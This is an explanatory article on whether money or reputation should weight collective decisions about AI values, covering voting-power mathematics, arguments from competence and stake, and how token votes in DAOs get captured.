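# Keeping money and reputation from weighting collective decisions about AI values

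## What does it mean for money or standing to weight a decision about AI values?

In a collective AI-value decision, a group decides how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should behave where people's values differ. The group might be a few hundred citizens drawn by lot, the customers of one company, or everyone who holds a certain digital asset. A rule combines their opinions into a single result. Money weights the decision if the rule gives more say to people who own more, and standing weights it if people whom others have rated highly get more say.

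When a user asks a chatbot which side is right about abortion, the model can offer an opinion, lay out the arguments on both sides, or decline to answer. People disagree about which is proper. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes how it intends its models to handle such questions in a document called the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults that an early version used for them, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Many people would accept those defaults, but someone who thinks that one side is defending a grave wrong may see deliberate neutrality as taking the wrong side.

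Published lists of principles raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few would disagree with any of the five, and that they often conflict. Because they conflict, the real dispute is over which value gives way. Developers also disagree on substance. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare in its code of conduct for AI, while Anthropic says in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude that it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

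No electorate wrote these documents. At the panel that Harvard Gazette covered, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that Anthropic has been open that its constitution is not one "flowing from the governed". OpenAI has at least consulted the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the document in some places where the two differed.

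Such decisions reach people who took no part in them and own nothing connected with them. The Model Spec covers the models behind OpenAI's own products and also its API platform, as OpenAI (2025) states, so it extends to services that other firms build on those models. A user can override some of its principles in conversation, but thezvi notes that the top level of instructions comes from the Spec alone. And some of the people affected never open the product. A political candidate has an interest in how a chatbot describes her to voters, whether or not she uses it. A shareholder who dislikes a company's decision can sell the shares, and she has no comparable exit. (The decisions bind imperfectly, too: OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text.)

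### The counting rule

Konya, Turan and colleagues picture people's judgements as a large table. In Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, each row stands for a person, each column for an item such as a value statement or a wish for the future, and each cell records how well that item fits that person's will. To get from the table to a decision one needs a rule of aggregation, and they decline to say which rule is right. The simplest family of rules is the weighted sum:

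S(a) = w₁·r₁(a) + w₂·r₂(a) + … + wₙ·rₙ(a)

Here S(a) is the score of option a, rᵢ(a) is participant i's rating of that option, and wᵢ is the weight by which the rule multiplies that participant's rating. The option with the highest score wins. In a yes-or-no vote, every rating is 1 or 0. Dividing each score by the sum of the weights turns it into a weighted average without changing the ranking.

Money and standing can affect this formula only through w. Under equal weighting, each person has w = 1, whatever they own or have earned. Under token-weighted voting, w is the number of tokens a participant holds. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Token weighting is the usual starting point in a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, a group that holds funds or runs software through votes recorded on a blockchain. It resembles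 the one-vote-per-share rule of most public companies. Under reputation-weighted voting, w rises with the points or ratings a participant has earned from other participants.

Suppose five people must decide how a model answers the abortion question. Four of them rate "lay out both sides" at 0.8 and "give an opinion" at 0.3. The fifth rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. The table below keeps these ratings fixed and changes only the weights.

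| Rule | Weight of each of the four | Weight of the fifth | Average for "lay out both sides" | Average for "give an opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Tokens held | 10 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Reputation points | 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the four participants win by a comfortable margin of 0.24. Weighting by tokens lets the fifth overrule them. Under the reputation rule the four still win, but only by 0.07, and a few more points for the fifth participant would reverse the result. The result flips once the fifth participant holds more than about 38 percent of the total weight, well short of half, because that person's two ratings are further apart than those of the others. If that person exaggerates and rates the options at 0 and 1, the threshold falls to a third.

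Plutocracy is rule by wealth, which here means that influence grows at least in proportion to money. The token row is an example. Capture is a broader term for when a few participants or outsiders control a process and steer it to ends the other participants would not have chosen. Buying tokens is one way to capture a vote ("How does money take control of a vote counted by tokens?" describes actual takeovers), but a process with equal weights can be captured too. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many participants by opening many accounts. Under the equal rule, the fifth participant above needs only two extra accounts, because three identical ballots against four bring "give an opinion" to about 0.56 and "lay out both sides" to 0.50.

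### Weight and voting power

Voting power is how often a participant's vote changes the result. It depends on the participant's own weight, the threshold for passing a decision, and how the other participants' weights are distributed, so someone with 2 percent of the tokens often has far more or far less than 2 percent of the influence.

If three members have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass, no member can pass anything alone, but any two can. The member with 2 therefore has as much power as either member with 49. If one member instead holds 51 of the 100 votes, that member decides every question, and the other 49 votes have no effect, whether one person or forty-nine people hold them.

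The Banzhaf index, devised by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and rediscovered by John Banzhaf in 1965, measures each member's voting power. To calculate it, one lists every winning coalition and identifies the members whose departure would make it lose. Each such case is a swing, and a member's index is that member's share of all the swings. If members A, B and C have weights of 49, 49 and 2, the winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each pair loses if either member leaves, which makes six swings. ABC adds none, because any two members can win without the third. Each member therefore has two of the six swings and an index of one third. When one member has a weight of 51, that member's index is 1 and everybody else's is 0.

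Banzhaf's own target was the county board of Nassau County, New York. He took its members' weights to be 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1, with 16 needed to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, and the other three districts' representatives could never change an outcome, so the index gave one third to each of the first three and zero to the rest. Banzhaf seems to have had the board's rules slightly wrong, and the threshold was apparently 19. With that threshold, the two largest members have 30 percent of the swings each, the members with 7 and 3 votes have 18 percent each, and the two smallest have 2 percent each. Changing only the threshold therefore gives some power to three members who had none, and gives the member with 3 votes as much power as the member with 7.

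In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), a New York court cited Banzhaf and warned that any allotment of votes in proportion to population is prone to hidden defects. A small town with its own weighted seat might affect legislation less than it would as part of a larger district whose representative had one vote, like every other representative.

The index counts every coalition as equally likely, as if members voted by tossing coins. Critics have objected that real voters don't behave this way, and this weakness matters for decisions about values. If A and B share a religion or an investment strategy and always vote together, C never changes the outcome, even though its score on the index is one third. The index therefore describes what a set of rules makes possible before anyone knows who will side with whom. Predicting a particular vote requires information about the voters.

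In token votes, therefore, proportional weights need not produce proportional influence. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 percent of the tokens buys only another 2 percent of the total weight but, under simple majority rule, gains full control of the outcome. Averaged ratings avoid this jump as long as the result is itself an average, because each person's weight limits how far they can move it. But a developer usually has to pick one behaviour, and if the highest score wins outright, a small increase in weight can again change the whole outcome, as it did at 38 percent in the example of the five.

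### Four points where influence can enter

The weights are the most obvious place to look for unequal influence. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat control over AI more broadly, including who takes part at which stages, which design decisions are open to the group, and how the group's input affects the outcome. This suggests four points at which money or reputation can influence a decision.

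Rules about who may take part weight a decision before any votes are counted. A vote open only to token holders gives everyone else a weight of zero, however evenly the tokens are distributed among the holders. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone a system affects, which will often be the general public, and they stress that this includes more than the parties with an economic interest. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments.

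Then comes the count itself, where the weights do their work.

Before people can rate anything, somebody has to choose what they rate and how they will discuss it. This choice is unavoidable because there are too many possible items for everyone to rate them all. Konya and colleagues imagine that every human being contributes one item and then does nothing but rate items for a year, at ten seconds each. Together they would complete 0.04 percent of the possible ratings. Any real process covers a far smaller share, and whoever selects that share can keep an awkward question out of the vote. During discussion, a rich participant can pay for advertising and an admired one can persuade others, even though their own ratings have a weight of 1 like everybody else's.

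Last, someone has to act on the result. A company can adopt all of it, adopt only the convenient parts, or ignore it. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their set of stakeholders because it ultimately decides what the system will do. They also point out that a system can treat everyone's input equally by ignoring all of it. An equal count is therefore weak evidence of equal influence unless the result constrains the developer to some degree.

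### Equal say and legitimacy

Writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, have often started from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) observes that reasonable people hold conflicting moral beliefs and that no argument is likely to make them all agree. Even a developer who had found the true morality could not prove it to everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles people can accept as fair, and considers three routes: principles that different traditions already share, such as human rights; principles that people would choose without knowing their own position in society; and voting and discussion.

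The weights matter on the third route. Gabriel writes that one-person-one-vote can be seen as embodying equality, and that a democratic process can make a decision legitimate. He means that people have actually endorsed the principles, which makes the principles binding in a way that a good argument alone would not. It is harder to claim this legitimacy for a vote counted by tokens, because the holders of most of the tokens can endorse something that most people reject. Gabriel does not think voting settles the matter. He asks whether individuals or states should be represented, and in what forum. He also points to theorems in social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual preferences) which prove that every consistent method of ranking options from individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

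In an earlier proposal, from 2014, Hibbard (2015, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*) describes an AI system that would choose its actions by the average value people assign to possible futures. He admits that no rigorous basis exists for adding up different people's values, but argues that a system that could not combine them would have to serve one person's values, and that a powerful enough system would make that person a dictator. He builds equality into the calculation by confining every rating to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, which he likens to "one person, one vote".

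Equal weights alone would not protect the group of five above, because if ratings had no upper limit, the fifth participant could write 100 next to "give an opinion" and win with a weight of 1. With the bounds in place, nobody can add more than 1 to the sum, and a participant who rates every future the same has no effect on the choice. Hibbard also considers a version that counts a gain for a dissatisfied person more heavily than the same gain for a contented one. It applies the same curve to everybody, so wealth and rank still give nobody extra influence. He grants that the scheme relies on the majority, and that majorities have done terrible things.

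Social choice theorists say a rule satisfies anonymity if its result depends only on which opinions people gave, not on who gave them. This condition excludes both dictators and weighted votes. Bachmann and colleagues are less sure than Hibbard that it suits AI, because a system may affect some people far more than others, and those people may deserve more consideration. This is an argument for weighting by exposure to harm, which has little to do with wealth. "Why give some people's input more weight than others'?" covers it along with the arguments from expertise and investment. Bachmann and colleagues add that a democratic process should choose the weights, for instance a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to decide who sits on that council and how it counts its votes, and Gabriel also saw that voting on how to vote may lead to a regress.

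## Why give some people's input more weight than others'?

People who defend unequal weights usually argue that some participants know more, or that some have more to lose. The second argument underlies Bachmann and colleagues' proposal to weight people by their exposure to harm. Money and rank are not part of either argument, but people sometimes use them as measures, taking a large holding as evidence of a large stake or a high rating as evidence of good judgement. Each case therefore raises the questions of whether knowledge or stake justifies extra weight at all, and whether the proposed measure tracks it.

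### Competence

The argument from competence draws on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, exactly one of which is right, with each equally likely beforehand to be the right one. Each voter independently picks correctly with the same probability p. If p is above one half, adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, a majority of five 68.3 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If p is below one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 0 as the group grows.

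Real voters differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that the most accurate rule for such a group is a weighted majority in which voter i has the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

A voter who is right with probability 0.9 is nine times as likely to vote for option A if A is right as if A is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds on A by nine. A vote from someone who is right with probability 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.5. If voters' errors are independent, the group can combine their votes by multiplying the factors for everyone who chose A and dividing by the factors for everyone who chose B. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so each voter's weight is the logarithm of their factor, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. A voter who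 does no better than a coin flip has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the group does better by counting that vote for the other side.

Suppose an expert is right with probability 0.9 and four other voters are each right with probability 0.6. If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, the expert's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The expert outvotes all four, so the group is right 90 percent of the time. Under simple majority, the group is right if the expert is right and at least two of the four agree (0.9 × 0.821), or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the four are right (0.1 × 0.475), for a total of 78.6 percent. Equal weights therefore lower the group's accuracy by more than eleven percentage points. With the logarithmic weights, it would take six of the weaker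 voters to outvote the expert.

A group can sometimes decide better by combining its members' votes than by following its most accurate member. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. Simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time and either of the best members alone 90 percent, but optimally weighted votes are right 92.7 percent of the time. Under those weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. *Are Two Better than One* shows that in a group of three, simple majority beats the expert if any two members' optimal weights add up to more than the third's. A group whose members are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time should therefore follow its best member, but raising the weakest member to 65 percent makes simple majority optimal.

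All this assumes that somebody knows how likely each voter is to be right. In the group of five, following the expert beats a simple majority vote only if the expert is right more than about 73 percent of the time. If the group defers to a voter it believes is right 90 percent of the time but who is actually right 60 percent of the time, the group will also be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent under a simple majority vote.

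The weights can also mislead when errors are not independent. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, and the group should do the opposite of what they recommend. Here, each voter is more likely to be right when another is wrong. Experts who trained together usually pose the opposite problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for people who estimate a quantity, in which J judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about five independent ones, so adding up a hundred separate expert weights would badly overstate their combined knowledge.

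This carries over only partly to values. The question of how often a chatbot's answers about drug doses lead to injury has a correct answer, and past predictions can show who is good at finding it. Someone who believes in moral truth can assume that there is also a correct answer to whether the chatbot should give its opinion on abortion, but has no known answers to score anyone against. Gabriel asks which moral expert an AI system could learn from, and points out that studying what people do or believe cannot settle the matter, because they may be mistaken. It is also doubtful that people's moral judgments are independent, because people tend to get their convictions from the same churches, families and parties as their neighbours.

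Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, we can count as correct whatever an infinitely large electorate would choose by majority. This definition works for predicting a referendum, but using it to weight opinions about values would give more weight to people with typical views. Someone who regularly sided with the minority would have a probability of being correct below one half, and so would get a negative weight.

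### Extra votes for the knowledgeable

Mill gave the classic defence of unequal votes, which predates this mathematics, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He held that everyone should have a voice, but that an equal voice was "a totally different proposition". When two people with a shared interest disagree about it, one must give way to some extent, and he thought it worse for the wiser to yield. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, so he proposed judging by group and giving two or more votes to employers, foremen, bankers, members of the professions and graduates. Anyone, however poor, could earn the same privilege by passing a voluntary examination. But he argued that the privileged class must never have enough extra votes to outweigh the rest of the community, because it would then pass laws in its own favour.

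Mill refused to attach extra votes to property. He argued that getting rich depends far more on chance than on merit, and that a privilege founded on wealth would always be "supremely odious". He was not perfectly consistent, since he would have kept the double votes that some property owners already had until a better test of education existed. Turner notes in *What justifies electoral voice?* that Mill would also have denied the vote to people who paid no tax. Still, Mill is the best-known champion of plural voting, and his views give almost no support to votes in proportion to tokens.

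The philosopher Jason Brennan makes an argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, that is harder to answer. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) defends a competence principle, which holds that high-stakes decisions imposed on others by force must be made by competent and reasonable people in a competent and reasonable way. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2016) quotes his comparison with being forced to have an operation by an incompetent surgeon. A doctor's knowledge doesn't make her anybody's boss, and Brennan agrees, in the passage that Econlib (2011) reproduces, that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power. He argues instead that incompetence is a reason to withhold it.

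The principle fits decisions about AI only loosely. A company that sets a chatbot's default tone doesn't force anyone to use it, though a government that used the same model to decide on benefits would be closer to Brennan's case. If the principle did apply, token voting would violate it too, because people can buy tokens without showing that they are competent.

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), answers Mill without claiming that all citizens are equally wise. He grants that a well-educated population governs itself better, but denies that this justifies extra votes for the educated members of a mixed population. Educated people may differ from the rest in other ways that harm their judgement, for instance by coming mostly from one class or race, and the harm may cancel the benefit of their education. One could correct for this by choosing a sample of the educated that matches the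 population by race, class and gender, but the sample might still contain too many people with a bias that nobody can measure or has thought of. In Estlund's view, a rule for distributing power must be justifiable to everyone whose objections are reasonable. Given the history of such privileges, he considers the suspicion of a hidden bias reasonable even if it happens to be false.

That is a demanding standard, and critics have replied that hardly any political system could meet it. Estlund accepts the awkward consequence that his argument also rules out giving victims of injustice extra votes for understanding injustice better. He says that he is not defending equal votes. But one can restate part of his worry without the standard. Ingham and Wiens argue that voters picked for their observed competence will often be more likely than those left out to have other traits that lead them to make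 mistakes. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) adds that a voter exam can test some forms of knowledge but not whether someone is motivated to vote morally. Brennan replies, in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*, that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection altogether.

A developer might give machine-learning engineers double weight in a vote on how its model should discuss religion. The engineers know better than most people how models fail, but that doesn't tell them what believers are owed. They are also likely to be younger, richer and less devout than the model's users, so Estlund's suspicion would hardly be conjecture in this case.

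### Stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), would replace equality with the principle that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, so strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. One person, one vote is then the special case where everyone's stakes are about equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections. The principle also explains why a town decides about its own streets and why nobody else may decide what you believe.

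They support it with a short theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i's interests fare under option x. Let f be a function that rises ever less steeply, so that the same improvement counts for more if the person is badly off. For a choice between x and y, give each person the weight

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher total of f(Iᵢ). This is because the weights of x's supporters add up to the total gain from x, and the weights of its opponents add up to the total loss. Suppose x would bring four people a gain of 1 each and a fifth person a loss of 6, with f already applied. Under equal votes x wins by four to one, but under these weights it loses by six to four. The group still needs a vote, because a weight measures how much a person has at stake, not which option they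 prefer.

The curve f counteracts wealth by giving a better-off person less weight for the same loss. If f is the square root, someone whose interests fall from 9 to 4 has a weight of 1, while someone whose interests fall from 100 to 95 has a weight of about 0.25.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention shareholder votes in proportion to equity as a familiar example of the idea, and the economic case for one share, one vote uses similar reasoning. Shareholders receive what remains after a company has paid its lenders, suppliers and staff. Someone who owns a tenth of the shares bears a tenth of the cost of a bad decision, so they have more reason to get it right than someone who owns a thousandth. Proportional votes also make it harder for someone with little to lose to steer the company at the other owners' expense.

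The argument for weighting votes by shares works as long as the voters' only interest is the return on those shares. At Oracle's annual meeting in November 2026, shareholders cast an advisory vote on executive pay, which included $131 million for the founder, Larry Ellison. Wise (2026), in *Larry Ellison overrode Oracle vote against his $131M payout*, calculated that holders of 71.4 percent of the other shares voted against the package. It passed because of Ellison's 1.16 billion shares. He received all of his pay but, as an owner, bore less than half of its cost. The size of his holding reflected his exposure to Oracle's share price accurately enough, but the other shareholders could learn little from it about his interest in this vote.

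A token holding is an even poorer measure of a person's stake in how an AI system behaves. Someone who owns a million tokens of a project stands to gain or lose with their price. That interest is roughly the right thing to measure when holders are deciding how to spend a fund they paid for. But a patient who relies on a chatbot's medical advice, or a candidate whom it describes to voters, may have a great deal at stake and own no tokens. The holder's financial interest can even conflict with the interests of such people, for example if a flattering model keeps users paying. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by human flourishing instead of narrow financial interest, so under their principle owning a million tokens does not in itself entitle anyone to more weight. They note that earlier defenders of property qualifications assumed that only taxpayers were concerned in political decisions,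 and token voting rests on a similar assumption.

Weighting by real exposure remains a serious proposal, but it is hard to carry out. The theorem requires a separate weight for each person and each pair of options. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this can be tedious, and think a rough version will do. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, accept the general idea of weighting votes by how much a decision affects people, but find serious faults in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and propose a different criterion. If participants report their own stakes, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Quadratic voting is meant to discourage this by making each additional vote on an issue cost more. If officials or the developer estimate the stakes instead, people end up arguing about the weights rather than the decision.

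### An equal say apart from results

In the arguments so far, a vote has been a tool for reaching good decisions. Many philosophers think an equal say matters for a different reason, which would hold even if unequal votes produced slightly better outcomes.

Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. He concludes that this requires giving people equal power over matters that a society can settle only one way for everybody. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who report the argument, reply that when stakes are unequal, equal votes let people with small stakes outvote people with larger ones. Their reply is strong for a decision about a road through one village, but weaker for one about the general principles of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, because most people's stakes in those principles are hard to tell apart.

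Disagreement is another reason to weight people's input equally. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron observes that people differ about justice in good faith and still need common rules. He argues that majority voting gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving someone else's less. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero similarly presents the equal vote as a natural suggestion among people who want to act together but cannot agree on what to do. On this view, weighting people by their wisdom assumes an answer to the question in dispute, since each side thinks the other's judgement is poor.

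Niko Kolodny argues that if some people have a greater opportunity than others to influence decisions that bind them all, the others are subordinate to them, whatever the decisions turn out to be. For example, a token holder who controls a vote on an AI system's values might always choose what most users want. The users would have no complaint about the results, but they would depend on one person's goodwill, so Kolodny's objection would still apply in full. The objection also applies to the developer if it can set aside the participants' result, because that power places the developer above all of them.

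Brennan rejects all these arguments. In *Against Democracy*, he argues that no one has a fundamental right to any share of political power, and that citizens instead have a right to competent government. Estlund also doubts that equal votes are an ideal to defend everywhere, and cites the greater voting power of legislators and of people in small American states. The disagreement narrows when someone has to set the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat all adults above a threshold of moral competence alike, because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them and a low official rank would hurt. Someone can therefore reject equality in principle and still support one vote each on a question of values.

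### Minorities, and people with power outside the vote

When votes are equal, a majority that cares little can override a minority that cares a great deal, or one that is right. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley gives the example of a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim. If the town votes on every building, it will probably refuse a mosque. He distinguishes democracies that let people with different ideas of the good life share control from those that impose the majority's idea on everyone, and he puts the demand that models reflect majority opinion in the second group. He also predicts that a model with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution and more conservative than those who call for democratic AI expect.

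Weighting votes by stakes might protect the mosque, but if 80 percent of the town believe that a false religion sends people to hell, they can claim an enormous stake of their own. A right would protect it more reliably. Gabriel describes rights as claims of individuals against collectives that "resist aggregation", so no total of votes, however weighted, can override them. For AI, this means not putting some questions to a vote, such as whether a model may help to persecute a religious group, and letting each user decide what concerns only that user. Gabriel warns, however, that it may be hard to guarantee that a system that learns by maximizing a score will respect rights. Where a decision can be divided, the group can also share it out. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* argues for averaging or sharing instead of winner-takes-all votes, and cites Italy's public broadcaster, whose channels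 go to different political parties.

Evolution, by contrast, is a question of fact. The competence argument applies fully to such questions, but a group can use what experts know without giving them extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider it legitimate for experts to have more influence than others during discussion, provided it works through public reasons that voters have thought about and accepted. Influence from charisma or reputation alone does not meet that condition. If a group were deciding whether a model should discuss drug doses with teenagers, doctors would estimate how many injuries each policy might cause or prevent, and the participants, with one vote each, would decide what risk is acceptable. This division is imperfect because experts make a small value judgement when they choose which injuries to count.

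A more practical objection is that equal weighting may never happen where the stakes are highest. In online debates about who should set the aims of an extremely powerful AI system, some writers call an equal say for all living humans so implausible that it is hardly worth discussing. They expect a handful of powerful people to strike a deal instead. Others reply that equal weight is the only option obvious enough for rivals to agree on without fighting over everyone's share, and that it is simple enough for outsiders to check. Even if the skeptics are right about what will happen, that is no reason to think the powerful deserve more weight.

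Bargaining theory offers a middle way between a deal and a vote. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that parties choose the option with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is what party i gets from the option, and dᵢ is what that party would have if the talks failed. Suppose one policy gives four people a gain of 3 each and the fifth nothing, and a second gives all five a gain of 2. A majority prefers the first policy, which also has the larger total gain, 12 against 10. But the product of the gains is zero for the first policy, because one person gains nothing, and 32 for the second. Choosing the policy with the larger product therefore protects the fifth person without giving that person's input extra weight.

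The formula treats all parties alike, but d, the amount each would get without an agreement, can differ between them. If two people divide 10 units and would each get nothing without an agreement, the product of their gains over d is largest when each gets 5. If one of them could secure 6 units alone, the product is largest when that person gets 8 and the other gets 2. A company that can release its model whether or not the public agrees has the same kind of advantage, and so does an investor who would lose little by walking away.

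## How does money take control of a vote counted by tokens?

To win a token vote, someone needs more tokens than the people who vote against them. In most DAOs those voters hold a small part of the supply, so someone can take control with much less than half of the tokens. How much less depends on the steps a proposal has to go through and on how many holders pay attention.

### The life of a proposal

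A DAO's rules are written into a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. Many DAOs build their contracts from ready-made parts. OpenZeppelin, for example, publishes modules that count votes for, against and abstaining, set the quorum (the minimum turnout) as a fraction of the token supply, and delay when a decision takes effect.

In many DAOs, token holders can't vote until they register their tokens, usually by delegating the votes to themselves or somebody else. A delegate can collect votes from thousands of holders who don't want to read every proposal. Anyone with enough votes, including delegated ones, to meet a minimum called the proposal threshold can submit a proposal. The threshold mainly keeps out spam. A proposal has a description for people to read and a list of actions for the contract to carry out, such as sending money to a certain address, but nothing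 forces the description to match the actions.

The contract next takes a snapshot of balances at a particular block, which fixes how many votes each account has. A block is a batch of transactions, and Ethereum, the blockchain behind most of the cases below, adds one about every twelve seconds. Voting usually lasts several days. If the proposal passes, another contract, called the timelock, holds it in a queue for a set delay. In OpenZeppelin's design the timelock also has to hold the DAO's assets, so nobody can spend them without waiting. When the delay ends, the contract executes the proposal's actions. Unless the DAO has given somebody a veto, no person has to approve the result, so the contract will carry out even an absurd decision that a developer polling the public about its model could refuse.

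### What a majority costs

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens and 5 percent of them usually vote. Someone who buys 5,000,001 tokens from holders who never vote can outvote all the regular voters, even if they all object. In this worst case, the buyer needs slightly more than 5 percent of the supply. If the buyer gets the tokens from active opponents instead, each purchase also removes a vote from the other side, so slightly more than 2.5 percent is enough. If the regular voters are split 60 to 40 against the proposal, the buyer only has to overcome the difference, which is 1 percent of the supply.

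A quorum of 4 percent would not help in the worst case, because the buyer's own tokens would meet it. The DAO could roughly quadruple the buyer's cost by raising the quorum to 20 percent, but ordinary proposals would then fail because only 5 percent of the tokens vote on them.

If all the tokens together are worth $200 million, 5 percent of them cost about $10 million, or somewhat more because heavy buying pushes up the price. Suppose the DAO has a treasury of $30 million and its contract lets a majority send that money anywhere. A buyer who wins the vote with these tokens makes about $20 million, even if the tokens are worthless the next day. Something like this happened to BonkDAO in July 2026. An attacker gathered enough tokens to reach the quorum and passed a proposal that moved about $20 million out of the treasury, according to CoinTurk's *Term Labs, yönetişim açığı sonrası 8,5 milyon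 dolar kaybetti*. In March an attacker put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, a lending service, with tokens that cost only about $1,800, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

Turnout is often low even when a lot of money is at stake. At the lending protocol Aave, holders narrowly approved a $51 million budget request from Aave Labs, the company that develops it. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* reports that less than 8 percent of the circulating tokens voted and 52.6 percent of those votes were in favour, so about 4 percent of the circulating supply was enough to approve the request. Marc Zeller, a delegate who opposed it, said that three large wallets linked to Aave Labs had overridden everyone else. Zeller was not a neutral observer, but the low turnout makes his claim plausible. Protos' *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid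 ‘looting’ claims* describes a vote in June 2026 at Abracadabra, the issuer of a token meant to track the dollar, where a proposal to hand control of assets to a new group passed with only two votes cast, by voters who together held more than 5 billion tokens.

### Who holds the votes

In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper published in March 2026, Born, Gati and colleagues examined four large protocols: Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap. They gathered data on token holders and voters for November 2022 and May 2023 and tried to identify who was behind the biggest accounts. Tens or hundreds of thousands of addresses held each token, but the top 100 held more than 80 percent of it. The pattern barely changed between the two dates.

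That figure probably makes control look more concentrated than it was. About half or more of the holdings in these protocols belonged to the protocols themselves or to exchanges, where people trade tokens. A protocol may keep its share in a treasury that never votes. An exchange's share may belong to many customers, and Born and colleagues could not separate customers' tokens from the exchange's own. Defenders of token voting can fairly point out that many of the largest wallets don't vote.

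But when these holders don't vote, control also costs less to buy, because a buyer doesn't have to outvote unused tokens. The people who do vote are another small group. Born and colleagues found that the top voters were mostly delegates, and could not identify about a third of them. A delegate can have great influence while owning very few tokens, so the people deciding the vote may have little to lose from a bad decision.

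Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined how many tokens could be used to vote. They chose 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, read their contracts and recorded the state of each on 1 September 2025. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that required registration, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. The table gives four of their figures.

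| DAO | Share of all tokens registered to vote |
|---|---|
| Uniswap | 19.2% |
| Compound | 19.2% |
| ENS | 4.1% |
| Goldfinch | 0.4% |

These figures are upper limits on turnout. Someone who acquired and registered another 4.2 percent of the tokens in ENS could have outvoted every token registered that day, even if all of them had been used to vote. Actual voting is even more concentrated. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier research in which three voters, on average, cast a majority of the votes on a proposal at Compound, and other research in which three wallets cast more than half of the votes in most of the DAOs studied.

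DAOs have sensible reasons for these hurdles. Registration can stop anyone from voting with treasury tokens or with tokens that staff have been promised but haven't yet earned. Fifteen of the DAOs also make voters lock their tokens for a time, which should favour people who care about the long run. Pahari and colleagues conclude that the hurdles nonetheless shut out many legitimate holders and leave power with the few who clear them. Registration also doesn't always exclude the tokens it could. One DAO had allowed treasury tokens to register, and five had allowed tokens that their holders had not yet earned. 19 of the 48 set no limit on creating new tokens, so a majority that controlled one of those contracts could in principle issue more to itself and make its control permanent.

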